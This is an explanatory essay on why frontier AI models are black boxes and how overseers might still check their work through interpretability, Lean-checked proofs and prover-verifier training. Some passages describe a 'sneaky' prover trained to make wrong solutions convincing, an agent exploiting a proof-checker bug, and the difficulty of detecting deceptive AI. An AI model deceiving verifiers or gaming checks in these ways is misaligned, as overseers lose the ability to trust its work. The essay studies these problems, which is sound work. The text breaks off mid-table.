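# Why the Most Capable AI Models May Remain Black Boxes, and What That Means for Their Oversight

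## What it means to call an AI model a black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without being able to explain how one leads to the other. In artificial intelligence, the term mostly refers to neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output by multiplying and adding huge quantities of numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and predict how it continues. The companies that build the most capable ones, called frontier models, cannot explain in any detail how these models work. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a panel of experts wrote for governments, compares developers' understanding of their models to people's understanding of growing brains or cells, rather than to engineers' understanding of aeroplanes.

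An aircraft inspector can ask what a part is for and get an answer from the people who designed it. Someone overseeing a language model can't rely on its developers for this, because they didn't choose what each part would do.

### A procedure that nobody wrote

A neural network consists of a short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. People write the program, which fixes the order of the arithmetic, while the weights determine what the arithmetic achieves. Engineers decide how many weights there are and where each one enters the calculation, but training sets their values.

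Training a language model starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a stretch of human writing, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program then looks up the token that did come next and computes a penalty, usually L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right token. Suppose the text reads "Practice makes" and the next word is "perfect". An untrained network with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives "perfect" a probability of about 1 in 128,000, for a penalty of 11.8. At a probability of one half the penalty would be 0.69. Calculus supplies, for each weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w, which tells the program whether a slightly larger w would raise or lower the penalty. The program moves every weight a small step in the helpful direction:

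w → w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. In practice each step averages over a large batch of predictions. IBM's *What does AI look like?* (2026), a lay guide to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, puts the number of steps in that model's training at around 100,000.

The penalty L measures only how well the network predicts. It does not favour a network that keeps one idea in one place or reaches its answer by steps a person could follow, so any arrangement of weights that lowers L is good enough. This is why Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic quoted in IBM's guide, says that researchers do not make neural networks but "kind of ... grow them". OpenAI similarly says in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that it designs the rules of training but not the resulting behaviours.

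### One word on its way through a model

Meta has published all 405 billion weights of its language model Llama 3.1 405B, so anyone with enough disk space can download them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, trace a text through the model in *A Full Description of an LLM*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The word "right" in a passage of 1,000 tokens can serve as an example.

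The program first looks up "right" in a table that holds a row of 16,384 numbers for each of 128,256 tokens. The row for "right" begins −0.00089, 0.01093, 0.00103. These numbers are weights, which training fixed and which are the same for every passage. The program copies the row into working memory, where the numbers change as it processes this text. These temporary numbers are called activations. A passage of 1,000 tokens starts with about 16 million of them.

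The next step, called attention, lets the activations for one token draw on those for earlier tokens. The model computes short lists of numbers called queries from the activations for "right", and computes keys and values from those for each token. It scores a query against a key by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Yudkowsky and Soares give a toy case in which the query (−1, 1, −2) scores 3 against the key (1, 2, −1) and 1 against the key (−2, 1, 1). Raising 2 to those powers gives 8 and 2, or shares of 0.8 and 0.2. If the two tokens carry the values (0, 3, 1, 2) and (2, −2, 0, 1), the query returns their weighted average, (0.4, 2.0, 0.8, 1.8). In the real model the lists are 128 numbers long, and each token has 128 queries per layer. One of them might in effect test whether the neighbouring words concern directions or correct answers, which would determine which sense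 of "right" is meant. If such a test exists, gradient descent produced it rather than a programmer.

A second step, the feed-forward network, expands the 16,384 activations for each token to 53,248, transforms them and reduces them to 16,384 again. "GLU Variants Improve Transformer", which tested several formulas for this step and introduced the one Llama uses, offers no explanation for why it works and credits "divine benevolence". Attention and the feed-forward network make up most of one layer. Llama has 126 layers, and each adds its result to its input. After the last layer, a multiplication turns the activations for the final token into 128,256 scores, which the program converts into probabilities for the next token. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

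A screen can display all of these numbers. Soares took two minutes and four seconds to read the first 32 numbers for "right" aloud, and at that rate the whole row would take more than seventeen hours. He and Yudkowsky write that he would finish knowing no more about what the word means inside Llama, and that nobody else on Earth knows either.

This is a little too strong, because rows taken as wholes do show patterns, even though nobody can say what the 500th number in a row stands for, and quite possibly it stands for nothing by itself. IBM's guide explains that the rows for animal words resemble one another, and so do the rows for foods. Google researchers working with an earlier word table took the numbers for "king", subtracted those for "man", added those for "woman", and got a result close to the numbers for "queen". The first and last layers of the network are easier to interpret than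 the layers between them, where the model does its processing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that the activations at the first layer encode little more than which token is present, and that researchers can read the model's next-word prediction directly from the activations at the last layer.

### No access, or no understanding

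Someone who calls GPT a black box may mean that OpenAI will not let outsiders look inside, or that looking inside would not help them understand it. People often switch between these meanings, but the two problems need different remedies.

Customers ordinarily have no access to a model's inner workings. They send text to a company's server and get text back. Auditors are often in the same position. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) points out that recent audits of leading systems relied mainly on queries of this kind. It contrasts this with white-box access, which lets auditors work directly with a model's weights and activations, and outside-the-box access, which covers the code, data and internal test results behind a model. A contract or a law can grant any of these kinds of access.

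A law cannot give anyone an understanding of how a model works. Llama's weights are public, but Llama is still opaque. OpenAI's engineers have all of GPT's weights, which puts them in the same position as a stranger who has downloaded Llama's. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares object to calling such models "open-source". Meta did not release the training program or the data, but even those would not include human-readable source code for the model's behaviour, because none exists.

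In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity: secrecy, when a firm or state hides its methods; technical illiteracy, when the people affected cannot read code; and a mismatch between machine learning, which handles thousands of dimensions at once, and human reasoning. Disclosure removes the first and expert help can address the second, but the third remains even when an expert has all the information she asked for. Building on Burrell, *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) stresses that opacity depends on the person as well as the system, so the same system can be clear to its engineer and opaque to its user. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, who introduced the idea in his work on computer simulations, likewise defined a process as opaque to a person at a particular time if she does not then know everything that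 matters about how it works.

People also treat some tools as black boxes by choice. A biologist can use a microscope for years without thinking about optics, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) distinguishes this deliberate neglect of detail from complexity that defeats comprehension. Most chatbot users also ignore how the model works, but unlike the biologist, they could not consult an expert who fully understands their tool.

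### What there is to understand

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) distinguishes three things people might mean by a transparent model.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Llama is far from simulatable. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a person doing 150 calculations a minute would need over ten million years to produce one token from a 1,000-word passage. A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a medical decision tree reads "blood pressure over 150". A model has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training method well enough, for instance, to prove that it will settle on a single solution. Mathematicians can prove this for simple linear models but not for deep networks. *How Complexity Contributes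 to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this lack of understanding of the training process "learning opacity", which it distinguishes from not knowing why a trained network gives a particular answer, and notes that it persists even for designers who can watch the entire training process.

None of this is unique to neural networks. Lipton observes that a deep enough decision tree, or a linear model with enough inputs, can be harder to grasp than a compact network. An online essay, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that even a simple model may be clear only because of its labels. It uses a textbook diagram in which rain and a sprinkler both make a pavement wet. The mathematics never uses the words "rain" and "sprinkler", so if they are replaced with random strings, the model behaves exactly as before, but the reader can no longer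 tell what it represents. A commenter made the fair point that five unlabelled quantities are still easier to work out than five thousand. Frontier models present both difficulties, since they have no labels and hundreds of billions of weights.

Lipton adds that humans are not transparent in any of the three ways. People explain their decisions in words afterwards, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision. Many language models now produce similar explanations before they answer, which gives an inspector something to examine that Lipton's 2018 scheme does not cover.

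### Four levels of inspection

| Level | What the inspector reads | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model's answers and actions | Permission to send it inputs |
| Written reasoning | The chain of thought, text in which the model works through a problem before it answers or acts | A developer willing to show the full text |
| Activations | The temporary numbers inside the model as it handles one input | The weights, or a developer who runs the tests |
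| Full mechanism | How the weights produce the activations and the behaviour | The weights, and methods that nobody yet has for a large model |

An experiment in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) shows how the levels differ. Researchers gave the company's model Claude the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". It wrote out no reasoning, so its behaviour showed only the answer. The researchers then translated its activations into words, using a tool that links patterns of activity to the tokens they make the model more likely to produce later. Partway through the layers they found "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". This change shows that the model used the pattern to get its answer, whereas a pattern found by reading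 the activations alone could have been a by-product.

The full mechanism would include much more, such as how the weights get from "spins webs" to "spider", and whether they do the same in other sentences. Conmy, Nanda and colleagues (2025) define the aim of mechanistic interpretability, the research field that works at this level, as understanding the computations that underlie a network's capabilities. OpenAI has done this for some very small behaviours in small models trained to be simple, such as closing a line of Python text with the right kind of quotation mark. The researchers found a handful of connections that could still perform the task when the rest of the model was removed, and the model failed at the task when they deleted only those connections.

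A model can therefore be readable at one level and opaque at another. Anthropic's researchers told Claude to copy out a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 in its head. Claude wrote only the sentence, but its activations showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The activations were only partly readable, because the patterns that the tool reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions that researchers hope are meaningful, also give a partial view. In the more familiar reverse case, a model writes out pages of sensible reasoning, but nobody can say which computation produced them.

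### Is "black box" the wrong name?

Some professional and amateur researchers who look inside models dislike the phrase "black box". *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026) describes a talk at Henry's university in which a slide called modern AIs black boxes and added that "no one fully understands how they actually work". Henry, an amateur researcher, agrees that no one fully understands them, but objects that the speaker confused being unable to look inside a model with not yet fully understanding what is there. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm's 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does, yet nobody calls the worm a black box. The software engineer Goedecke, in *AI interpretability is further along than I thought*, is impressed by how much researchers can now say about the concepts inside a model, though he grants that these are a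 fraction of the processing and that their labels are human guesses.

Henry is right that anyone with a model's weights can look inside it, and the spider experiment shows that doing so is sometimes informative. The worm supports his case less than he seems to think, because researchers have had a complete diagram of its 302 neurons for forty years and still don't fully understand how they work.

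The more serious reply is that someone can know all of a model's arithmetic without understanding how it works. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue also ran on numbers, but its engineers could have said what each one meant and what would happen if they changed it. Knowing the arithmetic of a language model is more like knowing the physics of a car, which can be complete and correct without explaining how the gears let two wheels turn at different speeds. Yudkowsky and Soares put today's understanding of AI at less than a thousandth of what Deep Blue's builders had. They admit that they did not calculate this figure, so it shouldn't count as evidence, but the contrast itself seems hard to deny.

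People can also overstate how well AI models are understood. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, and later told the UK Parliament the same. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, responded that almost anyone in machine learning should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had repeated the claim to the US Senate, conceded under questioning that it was untrue.

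So Henry's objection defeats the claim that nobody can see anything inside a model, but not the claim that nobody, developers included, can at present explain how a frontier model produces its behaviour. It also cannot settle how long that will remain true. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* holds that nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice. This is plainly true if understanding a system requires simulating it, since that would take a person ten million years. But people understand many things they could never simulate. A chemist can explain why water boils without following a single molecule, because the behaviour of the molecules can be summarised briefly. Whether the weights of a large language model can be summarised in the same way is an open question, and anyone who says the network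 is only "not yet" understood is assuming that they can.

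## Opaque and superhuman are different properties

Frontier models are opaque, and at some tasks they now outperform every human expert. Writers on AI risk often treat these two facts as a single worry. *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) lays out the reasoning. People have mostly built technology by understanding its mechanisms, but developers make AI systems by starting with random mechanisms and repeatedly adjusting them. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to do things that nobody wanted, and if those systems are also powerful, the results may be catastrophic.

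Many systems are opaque without being superhuman, or superhuman without being opaque. Opacity raises the probability that something goes wrong, and power raises the damage if it does. The two properties also create different problems for an overseer, the person who decides whether to rely on a system's output. She can't find out how an opaque system reached its answer, and when a system is superhuman at a task, she can't judge its answer by comparing it with what the best people would have produced.

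| | No better than the best people | Better than the best people |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A points-based scorecard. The overseer can redo the sum and dispute the points. | A chess endgame tablebase, or a calculator. She can check the steps. |
| Opaque | A small image classifier. She can look at the pictures and count the mistakes. | AlphaZero, or a frontier model on research mathematics. She needs evidence that is easier to check than to produce. |

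Doctors have used a scorecard called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. A nurse can redo the sum, and a cardiologist who thinks diabetes deserves two points can argue for it. If the score turned out to predict strokes better than any cardiologist, it would be superhuman at this task and no harder to understand.

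An endgame tablebase lists the best possible result for every chess position with up to seven pieces. A program builds it by working backwards from checkmate. It labels a position "lost in 0" if the player to move is in checkmate, and "won in 1" if one move reaches such a position. A position is lost if every legal move leads to a win for the opponent. The program repeats this until no position gets a new label, and the remaining positions are draws. Some wins take more than 500 moves, and no grandmaster could find them or explain why a particular king move is necessary halfway through. An overseer can still check the table. If an entry reads "won in 31", some legal move must lead to a position labelled "lost in 30" and none to a quicker loss, and she can check those entries in the same way, down to checkmate.

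A small neural network that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs is opaque for the same reason as a language model. But anyone can look at 1,000 photographs and count its mistakes. The count is a good guide to how the network will do on similar photographs, but a poor guide to how it will do on drawings. Checking can also fail because there is too much output to read. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, describes a colleague's worry that models write faster than anyone can read, so people skim, trust and move on. Sampling or hiring more readers can ease that shortage of labour, but more readers don't help when none of them is skilled enough to judge the output.

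AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is both opaque and superhuman. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* points out that nobody can explain one of its moves by looking inside for an idea like "control the center of the board". An overseer can't rely on a grandmaster to judge the move either, because AlphaZero plays better than grandmasters, but she can still see who wins the game.

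### Checking can be easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while with pencil and paper, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The check doesn't depend on the skill or honesty of the person who proposed the numbers. The pair is a certificate, which is evidence that lets someone confirm an answer she could not have found herself.

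*Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) uses the same idea to explain Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs. Every step of a Lean proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks the steps, and it is the only part anyone needs to trust, so the proof can come from anywhere.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, gives the best possible control over how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. Alpöge published no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean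 code than people have ever written. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge explained that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Other mathematicians had checked the proof by the next day. One of them, Rubinstein, describes his procedure in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He compiled all 175,187 files on servers at the University of Waterloo, confirmed that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and replayed every file through the kernel. He then ran a second kernel, nanoda, on the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on. None of the checks found an error. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community declared "full confidence" in the proof the same day.

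Nobody had to examine Claude's activations to establish any of this, and the theorem would still hold even if Claude's ideas about prime numbers had been badly wrong.

Nobody had to understand the proof either, which bothers some mathematicians. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that people have verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By his standard, he does not know that a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. That standard is fair if the aim is understanding. An overseer who only wants to know whether she can rely on the theorem needs the authority to be reliable, and there is some evidence that it is. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI announced 722 papers of results from an internal model, a little under half of them with Lean code.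 It has withdrawn three papers over a sign error, none of which had Lean code.

### What a checked proof leaves open

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, and someone still has to confirm that this is the statement she cares about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

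∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In Lean, ℕ includes zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. This mistake would be noticed because the kernel would reject every attempted proof. A statement that is true but isn't the intended theorem is worse, because Lean would accept a correct proof of it. For example, if the file said only that aⁿ + aⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers and n ≥ 3, an undergraduate could prove it, but the proof would establish next to nothing about Fermat's theorem. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warn that a green checkmark can appear for the wrong theorem in this way.

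Miranda advises letting the verifier check the answer and having a human check the question. This works well when the question is short. It worked for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib, a library of definitions that experts have checked by hand, already contained the statement. But the company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement alone depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that an AI wrote. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a garbled version would probably have been false.

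Readers can also assume that a certificate covers more than it does. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Buzzard found around 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary, and OpenAI never said otherwise. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's December papers on four-dimensional spheres covers one counterexample. One is enough to disprove the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, but the papers also argue that there are infinitely many such spheres.

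The kernel itself can be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains that each checker had its own bug and the proof exploited both. The Lean team pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) was sceptical of double-checking, because its author knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Counterevidence emerged two days later. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in security to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them.

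The Lean project has since added more checkers, including con-leche, which comes with a proof of its own consistency. Breitner (2026), who supervised con-leche, says in *Riemann con leche* that powerful AI made this urgent. Models had become very good at finding bugs, and people wondered whether an agent might exploit one rather than do the mathematics. He has not seen an agent do this without being asked. Mathematicians used con-leche on the Riemann proof, but *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) credits Claude with writing con-leche and its consistency proof. If con-leche had been the only checker, one model family would have supplied both the proof and the check. The official kernel and nanoda, neither of which came from Claude, had also accepted the proof.

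### Work that comes without a certificate

Certificates also exist outside pure mathematics. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk from March, describes how a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. The proof was possible because people can say exactly what a compression program should do. Decompressing a compressed file should return the original.

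Miranda thinks this could go a very long way, and that even love has a structure that someone could in principle express formally. She may be right, but an overseer can't use a specification that nobody has written. Suppose she asks a model whether to move her elderly father into a care home. A good answer depends on what he wants, how his illness will develop and how the family will cope, and no short calculation can settle any of these. She will learn some of this in two years, too late to change the decision, and she will never learn how the other choice would have gone. A plan for running a company or a five-year research project poses the same problem on a larger scale. Parts of it may have certificates, such as a proof or a program that passes its tests, but the decision about which parts to build does not.

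For such work, the obvious substitute is an argument that a person can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train a model to produce arguments of this kind. They worked with grade-school mathematics problems, to which they knew the answers, and with models from the GPT-4 family. Their idea of checkability has two halves. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z to problem x is correct and 0 if it is not, and let v(x, z) be the verdict of a verifier. Then a verifier can check a prover π if

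- c(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1 for every problem x (completeness), and
- c(x, π′(x)) = 0 implies v(x, π′(x)) = 0 for every prover π′ of the same kind (soundness).

Ideally, the prover is always right and convincing, and no similar model can make a wrong solution convincing. Real language models can only approximate this.

Training went in rounds. A small verifier first learned to score solutions as right or wrong. A much larger prover then practised in two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky". If the verifier scored a solution above the average for its problem, by an amount V′, the prover received

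reward = s · r · V′

where s is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and r is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Any other solution earned −1. A sneaky prover with a convincing wrong solution therefore got (−1)(−1)V′ = V′, as much as a helpful prover got for an equally convincing right one. In the next round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on a mixture that included these tricks.

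For comparison, they trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and in the end were largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, got slower and less accurate at judging them. After checkability training, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, and the prover was considerably more accurate than that model had been. It was still less accurate than the prover trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax". (Models with readable insides may have a cost of their own, which is a separate matter.)

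The result was encouraging, but the setting was easy. The contractors could have solved these problems themselves with more time, so the 45-second limit only imitated a gap in ability. The method also needed known correct answers, which don't exist for advice and plans. Training worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It did not work when the two had equal power, or when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's, possibly because it was too weak.

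Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method made the tax look larger than it has to be, because the same text had to serve as both working and explanation. They suggested training one model to solve the problem, without restrictions on how, and a second to explain the solution to people. Mathematicians are now attempting something like this by hand. Two days after Alpöge's release, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof, written with help from three companies' AI models. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright. A legible account of the full proof may well follow, but the explanation is currently much less complete than the certificate.

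One can also try to raise the overseer's level instead of bringing the output down to it. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and illustrated each with chess puzzles and their solutions. They tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, on such positions before and after a learning phase, and all four improved. This is a very small sample. If study made no difference and each player was as likely to do better as worse the second time, all four would still improve one time in sixteen. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and a proof of concept. Nobody yet knows how much weaker a player could be and still benefit from the lessons.

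Later work gives some reason for caution about what chess networks have learned. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) studied a different network, with 270 million weights, that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Its rating is about 2750 in ordinary chess but falls towards amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start in shuffled positions. The same strategic ideas apply in both games, so the network may have relied on familiar patterns more than on those ideas. This suggests testing a concept in unfamiliar positions before teaching it to anyone, though it doesn't undermine the result on AlphaZero.

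### Must a more capable model be more opaque?

Neither opacity nor superhuman ability logically implies the other. The tablebase plays seven-piece chess endings perfectly, yet its procedure can be described in a paragraph. The cat-and-dog classifier is opaque, although a child can do the same task. The 270-million-weight chess network is just as opaque when it plays badly as when it plays well, because its weights are the same.

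Someone who expects the most capable models to stay opaque can accept all of this. Chess tablebases stop at seven pieces because the number of positions grows too quickly, and nobody has written down a procedure for proving open conjectures. The serious version of this view is about tasks for which training is the only method known to work, so examples like the tablebase can't refute it.

The evidence collected here on trained models is mixed. The Decoder describes a study in which DeepMind, Google and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, and the correspondences emerged during training, so in this respect the network became easier to read as it improved. The correspondences don't cover any concepts AlphaZero may have that people lack. By contrast,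 when OpenAI trained a prover for correctness alone, its written solutions became harder to follow as its accuracy rose. That finding concerns the prover's text rather than its activations, and the helpful prover improved without its solutions becoming harder to follow in the same way. What training rewards seems to matter at least as much as how capable the model becomes.

### Would reading a model be enough?

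If interpretability succeeded completely, an overseer could read everything that a superhuman model believed and wanted. She could then tell whether it was lying to her, which is the goal of research on "eliciting latent knowledge", but she still couldn't tell whether its beliefs were correct. A model can sincerely believe that a plan will work and be mistaken, and if it knows more about the subject than anyone else, nobody could notice the mistake.

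The Riemann proof shows how different reading something can be from judging it. Each of its 17 million lines has an exact, public meaning, unlike the weights of the model that wrote it, yet mathematicians accepted the proof because a program checked it, not because they had read it. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish an explanation of a model's reasoning, which describes how it reached an answer, right or wrong, from a legible solution, which lets someone check the answer regardless of how the model reached it.

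Cold Takes also treats the problems separately. One is the Lance Armstrong problem, named after the cyclist who won seven Tours de France while hiding his doping, which is how to tell whether an AI is well behaved or only good at appearing so. Looking inside the model might help with that. Another is the "first contact" problem of AI far more capable than people. Cold Takes expresses doubt that solutions to the earlier problems would keep working on such AI.

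This may slightly understate the value of being able to read a model. People rely on surgeons whose work they can't judge, and it helps them a lot to know that a surgeon is honest. But surgeons also have track records and colleagues who can spot their mistakes. A superhuman model proposing a one-off plan has no track record with such plans and no human colleagues who could spot its errors, so an overseer who knew it was honest would still be unable to test its opinion.

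Certificates have the opposite limitation, because they verify the answer but not the model that produced it. A file that contains a valid proof can also contain code that deletes everything on the reader's computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean that its AI had written to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, he put them in a sandbox before trying to compile them.

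## The case that the most capable models will stay opaque

An overseer who could read a frontier model could at least find out whether it was lying, but many AI researchers doubt that anyone will be able to do this reliably for the most capable models. Their predictions differ because "opaque" can mean anything from "nobody can account for every calculation" to "the model no longer writes down much of its reasoning".

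### What AI researchers predicted in 2023

The most cited evidence is an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). (Katja Grace also co-wrote the argument about powerful black boxes described earlier.) Grace and her colleagues asked some of these researchers whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. By "true reasons" they meant that the AI correctly explains its own decision-making in a way people can understand, whether or not the decision is good.

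Only 20% of the 912 people who answered gave this better than even odds. In the journal version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 26% thought it very unlikely (a chance below 10%), 35% unlikely (10–40%), 20% about even, 15% likely and 5% very likely.

Respondents were more hopeful about 2043. Their median answer was an even chance that at least some state-of-the-art systems would by then be trusted to explain their actions accurately. They may have expected explanations to improve over fifteen years, but the difference could also come entirely from the wording, because "at least some" systems is a much lower bar than "typical" systems.

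The survey is good evidence that AI researchers distrusted the explanations users would get, but much weaker evidence about interpretability, because neither question was about what experts could learn by studying a model's weights. A respondent who expected Anthropic's researchers to interpret models easily by 2028, but expected chatbots to keep giving customers made-up explanations, should have answered "unlikely".

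There are also general reasons to doubt these forecasts. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and small changes in wording changed some answers a lot. Respondents gave machines even odds of outperforming people at every task within 17 years when asked to name a year for each probability, but within 34 years when asked to name a probability for each year. They also gave AI even odds of solving a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list within 27 years, by about 2050. The Riemann hypothesis is on that list, and the Lean-checked proof described earlier, which Alpöge found with Claude, came after about three years. This could shift the forecast about explanations either way, because faster progress brings more complicated models sooner but also better AI tools for studying them.

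A larger survey in mid-2024 did not repeat the question. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think that asking researchers for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided they are. They instead asked 4,260 researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Black boxes, a category that included explainability and transparency, came up in 3.8% of answers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use. This is weak evidence of what researchers expect, because someone can be sure that models will stay opaque and still worry more about fraud.

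### What the specialists predict

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to believe that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards, which makes his later doubts particularly useful evidence. In May 2025 he wrote that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing was on course to provide them for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable". He added that he wasn't very confident in his forecast, partly because he couldn't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

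Two months later, Nanda discussed his change of mind with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin summarized Nanda's view as that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", but that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still help a good deal. Nanda said that even "mediumly" reliable detection of deceptive AI would be incredibly helpful. Google DeepMind has since changed its research strategy to match this more modest aim.

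Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp. They would rather study large-scale patterns in a model's activations, much as meteorologists study pressure systems instead of individual molecules. They doubt that researchers can work out the full mechanism, but they think people can learn to read and adjust properties such as honesty.

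*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told journalists in September 2026 that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, which writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. The company says it did not intend this, and it disputes a report that a new technique made the model's thoughts less transparent.

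Other well-known statements describe current difficulties or call for action more than they forecast opacity. According to Chicago Booth's *Can we break open AI's black box?*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", in an essay that urged people to fix the problem. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as saying in September 2026 that auditing models was "starting to get really hard". In the same sentence, he called for new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability, to keep up. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned in *Science* in June 2026 that AI is outpacing people's grasp of how it works. But TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling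 to keep up with AI* describes them as seeing a "narrowing window", which is a reason to hurry rather than give up.

| Forecast | Who makes it | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will have a full account of how a frontier model works | Nanda; Hendrycks and Hiscott | They think it may be impossible for people, and Nanda allows that AI researchers could change this |
| Nobody will detect deception with high reliability | Nanda | He means superintelligence and current lines of research |
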